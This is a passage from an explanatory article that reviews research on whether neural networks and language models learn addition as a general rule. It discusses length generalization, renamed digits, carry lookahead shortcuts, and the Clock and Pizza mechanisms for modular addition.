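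But if a network knows the rule and merely runs out of memory, it should fail at about the same length however long its training sums were. Zhou and colleagues trained networks of the same size on different ranges. Networks trained on up to 10 digits could not add longer numbers at all. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Since a network of this size can learn to add 45-digit numbers, lack of capacity doesn't explain why it failed at 26 digits after training on 20. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because the researchers used more training sums for the shorter ranges. The network had failed to learn something that training on longer numbers would have taught it, whether about adding or about finding the digits.

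Wrong answers can also help show whether a network has learned a rule. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number. This looks like occasional slips in a procedure that otherwise works. Networks with other position codes often stopped too early because they could not find the beginning or end of the sum, a mistake that random slips would not produce.

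A steep fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that a rule is missing, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens at each step, and that the resulting errors build up until they push it to a wrong answer. They express the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ as the probability that the total error stays below a threshold $\tau$:

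$$a(c) = P\left(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right)$$

Here $E_1$ to $E_q$ are random errors whose typical size grows in proportion to $c$, and $q$ is roughly the number of ways the model can plausibly go wrong. Accuracy stays close to 100% while the errors are small compared with the threshold, then drops quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, three models that write out steps before answering. It fitted the results well on most of their eight tasks, whereas assuming a constant error rate per digit did not. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Accuracy collapsed on long versions even though the prompt contained a complete algorithm. Barman and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with length when they supplied a rule for addition. Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that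 the models were reasoning correctly and accumulating small errors, but other causes could produce a similar curve.

For addition, Flash and DeepSeek fitted the curve, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fit it at all. It did fit when prompted to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be odd for a system that always applied one general rule.

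The formula does not explain Lucie's drop in accuracy. For a task that repeatedly multiplies and adds, the steepest curve that Raju and Netrapalli report has a $q$ of about 14. Even on that curve, the task would have to become about 80% longer for accuracy to fall from 98.6% to 13.6%. Lucie's accuracy fell that far when the numbers grew from at most 30 digits to 31 or 32. A drop that sharp right at the edge of the training range is much better evidence than a steep fall at some other length that something is missing from what the model learned.

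A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned the rule. A network could instead use the table described earlier, which works out each digit of a sum from its own column and the two columns to the right. This method works on numbers of any length and would get about 64% of 100-digit sums right. A network that used column addition but made an average of one error every 200 columns would get 61% right. The two networks' accuracy would decline in almost the same way as the numbers got longer, although only the one using column addition could pass a carry across the whole number.

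## Do renamed digits and long carries expose a shortcut?

Longer numbers test whether a network can find digits in unfamiliar places as well as whether it can add them. An experimenter can instead keep the numbers at a familiar length and change something that doesn't affect the rule. Column addition works with any symbols for the digits, gives the same answer whichever number comes first, and can pass a carry through any number of columns. A network that relies on shortcuts might need familiar digits, a familiar order or short carries.

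### Digits under new names

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 leading language models on sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They then replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols. In one version, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt listed all 55 sums of two symbols, such as c + d = du for 9 + 1 = 10. It also included an explanation of column addition and two worked examples. With both ordinary digits and symbols, the models were prompted to write out their steps, so they did not answer in a single pass.

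The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |

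The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 7.5% or less on renamed digits, but that is Claude's score, and several models did better. Yan and colleagues concluded that the models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule.

In one of their examples, the model had to add dieh + aeir, or 1364 + 2638. It set out the columns properly. In the last column it correctly found h + r = da, wrote a and carried d. In the next column it correctly found e + i = c, but when it added the carried d it got c again, although the list in the prompt gives du. It also carried a symbol out of that column when, by its own working, there was nothing to carry. Its final answer was hcvah, or 49,524, instead of 4,002.

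### What renaming measures

Failure on renamed digits doesn't show that a system lacks a rule for adding ordinary ones. A pocket calculator adds by a rule, but it would fail this test because it has no keys for the new symbols. Similarly, a network might have a general procedure that works only on its internal codes for the digits 0 to 9, and be unable to connect the new symbols to those codes reliably. Success wouldn't prove that a model adds by a rule either, because it could translate the symbols into digits, add them by its usual method, even if that method relies on shortcuts, and translate the answer back.

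Even occasional mistakes in using the code would greatly lower a model's exact-match score. Translating a 20-digit sum takes up to 61 steps, 20 for each number and 21 for the answer. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would get all 61 right only 54% of the time, even if its addition were perfect.

Yan and colleagues' scores for the small model Qwen2.5-7B suggest that such errors explain much of the collapse. The table compares the model's accuracy on renamed digits with $0.75^n$, the accuracy of a system that gets each column right 75% of the time. Here $n$ is the midpoint of each length range.

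| Digits in each number | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–16 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (%) | 55.4 | 24.3 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| $0.75^n$ (%) | 56.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The two rows are very close, so in this test the model performed like someone who follows the column method but gets one column in four wrong. The pattern may not hold generally, because in another of the paper's tests the same model's accuracy fell much more steeply, from 29% on numbers of up to three digits to 0.07% on numbers of four to six digits.

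Difficulty with a new code doesn't explain all of the errors. Yan and colleagues also tried a code whose symbols were digits with shifted values, so that 0 might stand for 1. Accuracy on the shortest numbers dropped from 55% to 1.3%. Both codes have ten symbols, so this one should be no harder to keep track of. The usual meanings of the digits probably interfered. People would presumably find this version harder too, though perhaps not by so much.

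Further training gives stronger evidence that the models' skill was tied to particular symbols. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy on them rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on renamed digits fell from 0.6% to zero. If the training had improved a general procedure used for both tasks, accuracy on renamed digits should have risen too. Training on renamed digits raised accuracy on them to 31% and reduced accuracy on ordinary sums to zero. The drop on ordinary sums is harder to interpret, because the model may have kept answering in letters as it had been trained to do.

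Explaining how to add ordinary digits didn't help Qwen2.5-7B either. Another language model, acting as judge, rated its handling of carries as correct 74% of the time with the basic prompt, but only 45% on average with three prompts that spelled out column addition. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply stated rules. But the model already wrote out its steps with the basic prompt, so the longer prompts may have disrupted a routine that was working fairly well.

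Extra training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 raised the share of renamed sums that Llama-3.1-8B got right from 0.6% to 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the best score, at 56%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Addition in other bases

An earlier test kept the digits but changed the number base. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For example, 47 + 35 is 83 in base 9, because 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over. The column method is the same, except that 9 replaces 10 in the formulas. Of the 81 single-digit sums in base 9, 36 are written differently than in base 10, and the other 45 are the same.

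Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in five bases. To check that it could count in each base, they also asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, for instance, 20 follows 18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
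| Sum, single-pass answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sum, written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sum, written steps and 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, so its addition errors weren't simply a failure to interpret the instruction. But finding the next number takes much less work than adding, so this check only partly answers the objection about new codes. Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. It similarly had trouble with uncommon ciphers.

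The worked examples complicate this explanation. Sixteen two-digit sums raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 88%, although they contain only 32 columns, too few to cover all the single-digit sums in base 9. GPT-4 must therefore have worked out many base-9 sums that the examples didn't contain. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. They also found that models that did better in base 10 usually did better in other bases, and they concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

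They admit that their comparison may not be entirely fair, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. They suspect that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base if short of time, but could do well with enough time to think and correct their mistakes.

Models that write long chains of reasoning now get something like that time. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes examples of the steps they write in response to Wu and colleagues' prompt, including for 66 + 50 in base 7. One model added 6 and 5 to get 11, divided by 7 to get 1 remainder 4, and arrived at 146. It also converted the numbers to base 10, where 48 + 35 = 83, which confirms the answer. Both calculations used ordinary base-10 sums, so the model didn't need a separate addition table for base 7. A correct answer in another base can therefore show that a model follows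 a general procedure in its written steps, but not how it gets 6 + 5 = 11.

### A + B and B + A

Yan and colleagues also gave the models each pair of numbers in both orders. They report that some models got one order right and the other wrong for up to 20% of pairs, and they treat this as direct evidence that the models have not grasped the rule.

Most of these failures need no special explanation. Suppose a model gets 83% of its sums right and makes its mistakes at random. It will get exactly one of the two orders right for

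$$2 \times 0.83 \times 0.17 \approx 28\%$$

of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy was 83%, did so for at most 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 43% of the time, the same calculation predicts 49%, and the highest count was 27%. The paper's description leaves some doubt about whether these counts include failures in both directions. If they include only one, the predictions are half as large, about 14% and 25%, and close to the measured values. Either way, an unreliable adder would produce a similar number of failures or more.

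For a stricter and more informative count, the researchers had the models answer each problem ten times and counted only the pairs that a model got right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. Random slips would almost never produce this pattern. Llama-3.3-70B produced it for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B for only 25. For those pairs, the order clearly affected the answer, so something other than the digits in each column influenced the result. The models don't necessarily lack a rule for adding digits, since a network that locates digits by distance has to find the first and second numbers in different ways.

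### Looking one column back

Carries allow a sharper test because we can work out exactly where a particular shortcut will fail. For example, a network might look only one column to the right and add a carry only if the digits there add up to 10 or more. It would go wrong only when those digits add up to 9 and their column itself receives a carry.

This rarely happens in random sums of numbers from 0 to 999. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. An error can start in two ways:

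- The units add up to 10 or more and the tens add up to 9. The chance of this is 0.45 × 0.10 = 4.5%.
- The tens add up to 10 or more and the hundreds add up to 9. The chance of this is also 4.5%.

The two cases can't occur together, because the tens can't add up to both 9 and 10 or more. If the tens and the hundreds both add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, the first case already includes the sum. The shortcut therefore fails on 9% of random sums.

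In 999 + 1, the shortcut gets the units right, because 9 + 1 = 10 gives a 0. That sum also produces a carry, so the shortcut gives another 0 in the tens column. In the hundreds column it gives 9, because it checks for a carry by adding only the tens digits, 9 + 0, and leaves out the carry from the units. The hundreds digits also add up to 9, so it puts nothing in front. Its answer is 900 instead of 1000.

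A score of 91% on random sums would not reveal this shortcut, because a network that used full column addition but made a random error in 3% of columns would also score about 91% (0.97³ ≈ 0.91). On sums where a column whose digits add to 9 receives a carry, the network using column addition should still score about 91%, while one using the shortcut should score zero. A few dozen such sums would be enough to distinguish them.

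A shortcut that looks two columns back is harder to detect. On the same random sums, it would score 99.55%, because it fails only when the tens and hundreds each add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. For example, it would answer 999 + 1 with 000. Exposing a shortcut that looks further back takes a longer carry chain.

A language model may have memorized the familiar sum 999 + 1, so that sum is a poor test. An experimenter can instead use 647 + 358, which has the same carry chain but a less memorable answer, 1,005. The one-column shortcut gives 905 for this sum.

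Long carry chains are also very rare in random training sums. When the sums use ten-digit numbers, a carry that starts in the units column passes through all nine other columns in about one example in two billion. Even training on millions of sums therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to handle such chains. Failure on them is good evidence that the network has not learned the whole rule, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't have learned it from more suitable examples.

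### How far language models look ahead

Language models write the leftmost digit first, so looking one column towards the units means looking one digit ahead in the answer. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models use a shortcut of this kind. In their version, when the next column adds up to 9, the model guesses whether there is a carry instead of always assuming there is none.

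They tested the idea on single-pass answers to three-digit sums, with 100 sums for each carry pattern. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time. The table gives the percentage of sums where these models got the first digit right.

| Sum of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 |
| Below 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 |
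| Above 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 |

The errors cluster where a one-digit lookahead would cause them. All these sums have the same length and use ordinary digits, so neither unfamiliar positions nor unfamiliar symbols can explain the difference. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the collapse in accuracy on renamed digits.

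Still, the models did better than the proposed shortcut. Guessing would get half of the difficult sums right, and the models got 71% to 86%. Some information about the units must have influenced the first digit at least part of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues also argue that the shortcut predicts overall accuracy on the first digit almost perfectly. They predict 97.4%, while Gemma scored 97.1% with no worked example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which ten pairs of digits produce, while only one pair produces 18. With random digits, the digit sum would be 9 in 10% of additions, and the shortcut would get half of those wrong, for an overall accuracy of about 95%. This corrected prediction fits less well, and three of the four scores are above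 it.

The researchers also used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the first digit of an answer, probes identified the answer's last digit less than 24% of the time. They identified the middle digit more accurately. This is consistent with a short lookahead, but a network could get the first digit right without representing the last one. It would only need to represent whether the units produce a carry.

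Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got the first digit right in at least 99% of sums for every carry pattern. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply on such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. The researchers conclude that Llama uses the same one-digit lookahead. But it reliably passed a carry from the units to the hundreds within one token, so its difficulty may lie in passing information from one token's calculation to the next.

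Adding more than two numbers makes carries harder to predict, because a column can carry more than 1. With four numbers, looking only at the next column leaves the carry uncertain about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for two. Gemma got 97% of sums of two three-digit numbers right, but only 38% of sums of four. Baeumel and colleagues attribute such declines to limited lookahead, but this can't be the main cause, because Gemma got the units digit, which doesn't depend on a carry, right in only 58% of the four-number sums.

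They did not test larger models from the same families, so their results don't show how far ahead those models look. The shortcut also doesn't apply in the same way when a model writes out the carries before answering.

### What a missed carry means

The dispute over carries started with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that when the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and less than 10% of five-digit ones. Its developers noticed that it often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table".

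The reasoning is plausible. If a system has stored whole sums and lacks the one it needs, there is no particular reason for its answer to be off by exactly one carry. People who add column by column do make that mistake, and children's subtraction errors show that a mostly correct procedure can produce a wrong answer.

Readers on an online forum replied that a different kind of memorization would cause the same mistake. A network could memorize the sums of single digits and use them in each column without learning to carry. For 68 + 57, it would add 8 and 7 but keep only the 5 of 15, then add 6 and 5 and write 11, giving 115 instead of 125. On this reading, the missed carry shows that the network recalls answers digit by digit.

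The simplest form of this explanation doesn't fit GPT-3's scores. Two digits add up to 9 or less in 55% of cases, so a network that never carried, but wrote out the leftmost column's total in full, would get about 55% of two-digit sums and 30% of three-digit sums right. GPT-3 got 100% and 80%, so it must have carried most of the time, as another reader pointed out. But a network that looked one column back would also carry most of the time. It would get about 96% of two-digit sums and 91% of three-digit sums right, and all its errors would involve missed carries.

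Neither reading explains GPT-3's results on longer sums well. The one-column shortcut would get 87% of four-digit sums and 83% of five-digit ones right, far more than GPT-3 did. The accuracy of a person who occasionally forgot a carry wouldn't fall as steeply as GPT-3's either. GPT-3 must have had other difficulties with longer numbers besides missed carries.

To choose between the readings, an experimenter would need to know which carries the network misses. If it follows the column method but sometimes forgets to carry, it should miss carries from columns such as 7 + 5 as well as from columns that add up to 9. If it looks one column back, it should miss only carries that pass through a column adding up to 9. One forum reader also asked whether GPT-3 ever carried when it shouldn't, an error that guessing would cause but forgetting would not. Baeumel and colleagues' results suggest that later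 models do make this error. When the tens added up to 9 and no carry arrived from the units, Mistral got the first digit wrong in 29% of sums and Gemma in 14%, presumably by adding a carry that wasn't due.

GPT-3's developers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found only 17. For subtraction they found two. The search would have missed differently worded examples, such as one reader's imagined diet plan that mentions 350 calories at breakfast, 200 from one food and 150 from another. But even if it missed many of these, GPT-3 could hardly have memorized 80% of the test. However, the search could only test whether GPT-3 had memorized whole problems, and a network could learn the one-column shortcut without seeing any of them.

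A single wrong answer can also be ambiguous. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly gave 99,999,999 for 12,345,678 + 87,654,321, but gave the same answer for 12,345,678 + 8,765,432, which equals 21,111,110. The paper suggests that GPT-3 had memorized the first sum, which probably appears often online. That seems likely, but a network that lined up the digits from the left would get 99,999,998, which differs from GPT-3's answer in only one digit.

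Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* found a similar mixture of success and consistent error in a later model. When GPT-4 added two large numbers, most of its wrong answers had a thousands digit that was one too low, as if it had missed a carry from the hundreds. It got 70% right in a small first test. With random sampling turned off, it got 93.5% of 400 sums right, and a more forceful prompt raised that to 97.5%. Neither change altered the model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have been able to get most of those carries right. The errors in the first test showed how reliably it used that ability, but were weak evidence about whether it had a general method for carrying.

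## What small networks compute when they learn modular addition

Wrong answers give only indirect evidence of how a network adds, but if the network is small enough, researchers can work out the calculation from its weights. They have done this most thoroughly for *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. The sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$ is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $n$.

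Modular addition has no columns of digits, and each modulus allows only a limited number of sums. For example, there are 144 possible sums on a twelve-hour clock. A network could therefore memorize them all, and a researcher can check every answer it gives.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition, division and other operations modulo 97. Each number from 0 to 96 had its own token, which carried no information about the number's size or digits. Each network trained on part of the table of answers and then had to fill in the rest.

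In the most striking example from Power and colleagues, a network trained on half the division table got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. They called this late improvement *grokking*. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

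Grokking doesn't always happen. With larger training sets, accuracy on new problems tended to rise along with training accuracy. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table. A late jump in accuracy is weak evidence that a system has discovered a rule, because *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression and other standard statistical methods.

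### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one small network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these sums, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all the others right.

The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It uses several clocks, whose hands move by different amounts for each unit. On a clock with *frequency* $k$, the angle for the number $a$ is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which give the position of the hand's tip. It then combines the two numbers as in two identities from school trigonometry:

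$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If $c$ is the right answer, this happens on every clock. The network outputs the candidate with the highest score.

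On a twelve-hour clock, an ordinary hour hand moves 30° per hour, so 10 and 3 correspond to angles of 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. For 10 + 3, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The table gives the score of each hour on this clock and on a second one, whose hand moves 150° per hour.

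| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° clock | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 150° clock | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −1.00 | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

On the first clock alone, 2 and 12 score almost as high as the right answer. Adding the second clock increases the right answer's lead over the next-highest score from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers, the next-highest score on a single clock would be 0.998, so the network needs several clocks. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

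### Evidence that the network works this way

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the network's codes for the 113 numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in the formula above, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

A good match could still be a by-product of some other method. Nanda and colleagues therefore used *causal interventions*, which change a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as predicted. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the parts of the internal activity that carried the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers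 the same probability. These results are much stronger evidence than a test score because they link the answers to particular quantities inside the network.

They also tracked these measurements through training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. Over the next 8,000, the clock method gradually formed, while accuracy on new sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, a common training technique that continually shrinks all the weights, because the clock method works with smaller weights than memorization does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, although the million-step example from Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes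 competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

This result fits poorly with one part of the statistical account, the idea that training has little left to correct once memorized answers or shortcuts have removed most of the errors. Memorization had removed nearly all the training errors in these networks, but further training still replaced it with a general method.

### The Clock and the Pizza

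The identities require the network to multiply quantities that come from the two numbers. A transformer can do this with *attention*, its way of passing information between positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without it by training two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. Both could reach 100% accuracy.

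The normal network used the method above, called the *Clock*. The other used a method called the *Pizza*, which also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line, so the network can work out the answer from which "slice" of the pizza the midpoint is in.

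The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Numbers that are nearly opposite have midpoints close to the centre, which gives a weak signal. The scores on one circle therefore contain an extra factor that depends on how far apart the numbers are:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

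Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the codes for the numbers. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely on pairs at certain distances from each other. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Clock network got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

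These two methods don't account for every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had codes that met the paper's strict definition of a circle, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper doesn't explain the methods they used.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They treat both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each frequency in a network picks out a group of candidates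 near the answer on one circle, and the network chooses the candidate that the groups have in common. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy didn't fall in most settings. They also showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each design and also examined the original Clock and Pizza networks. At the stage where the two methods should differ, even the Clock network had the disc-shaped pattern of the Pizza. They concluded that the designs implement the same algorithm and that a pure Clock does not occur naturally.

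The Clock and Pizza designs do differ somewhat. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own tests, every difference between them was statistically significant, and the difference on one of the original measures was very large. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also responded to the combined angle, as the Clock design requires. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a scale where the original Clock network scored 0.85 and the original Pizza network 0.17. But this scale measures only whether a network's output scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high values in networks with no attention, so a high value doesn't prove that a network uses the Clock's multiplication.

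The disagreement is partly about how much detail belongs to an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programmers' versions of a standard search procedure, written with different data structures. At that level, the two are the same because both place the numbers on several circles and choose the answer on which the circles agree. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also learns periodic codes of this kind. The Clock and the Pizza differ in the details, namely how they combine the numbers and which sums they get wrong when damaged. Their accuracy when intact is identical, so measuring it would not reveal these differences.

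### A running count without number symbols

The networks in these experiments received a separate token for every number. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) used no number symbols. Instead, a network read between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a signal to start, then had to produce one response token for each demonstration token and stop. The quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 never appeared in training.

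A programmer might solve this task with a variable called Count, which rises by one for each demonstration token, falls by one for each response, and ends the task at zero. Grant and colleagues studied *recurrent* networks, which read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers. They searched for a part of the internal activity that behaved like Count, then transplanted it from one sequence into another. If a network has finished reading 5 tokens and receives the Count from a sequence of 8, it should produce 8 responses.

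When the demonstration and response tokens were different, the recurrent networks matched this program well, and larger networks tended to match it better. The count was spread over many neurons. In one network, two neurons seemed to track the count closely, but transplanting only their activity had the predicted effect 40% of the time.

The count also behaved less consistently than a variable in a computer program. Transplants failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, which resembles the effects of size and distance on people in many number tasks. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "graded" and "symbol-like". They note that small counts were more common in training, which might explain some of the effect.

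Whether researchers find a variable also depends on how they search for it. When the demonstration and response tokens were the same, the standard search found no good match. A more flexible search found Count with over 95% success, but it did just as well with a different program that keeps two separate counts. Researchers could therefore control the network through these variables, but they couldn't tell from this result which program it had learned.

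Small transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. At each step they reprocessed the whole sequence, in effect adding 1 for every demonstration token and subtracting 1 for every response. When the researchers replaced the internal state at the latest token with one from another sequence, the transformers behaved as if nothing had changed about 96% of the time. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer needs another layer for every update of a running count, unless it can write out the count as it goes. Two kinds of network can therefore be equally accurate even if only one contains the running count that a programmer would expect.

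### What each account can claim

A defender of the symbolic account can point out that the network from Nanda and colleagues performs the same operation on every pair of numbers. The identities are stated over the variables $a$ and $b$, and the same weights compute them for both 10 + 3 and 70 + 90. Marcus accepts that a network implements a rule if a single unit's activity can stand for any number, and an angle is a similar kind of code. But addition is an easy test of variable binding, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The networks trained by Power and colleagues also learned subtraction and division, where order does matter, although they needed more training examples than for addition. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for separate codes for digits and places hardly applies, since every number is a single token.

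On the statistical account, each frequency is a shortcut that narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and five of them leave only one, much as the last digit and approximate size of 68 + 57 were enough to give 125. This is a fair description, but it makes the statistical account harder to distinguish from the rule account. The network correctly answered almost all of about 8,900 sums it had never seen, so it had learned far more than its training examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, shared periodic features can represent the whole addition table without a separate entry for each sum. The network still needs a table of angles, but with one entry for each of the 113 numbers instead of one for each of the 12,769 pairs.

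The result fits the emergent view most easily. The method developed gradually, without built-in symbols, and its internal quantities are continuous and slightly inexact. The answers are still exact because the network only has to give the right candidate the highest score, and small errors rarely change which one scores highest. Grant and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. They regard symbolic rules as useful descriptions that networks can approach through training, but doubt that such rules are a complete account.

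### No larger numbers to test

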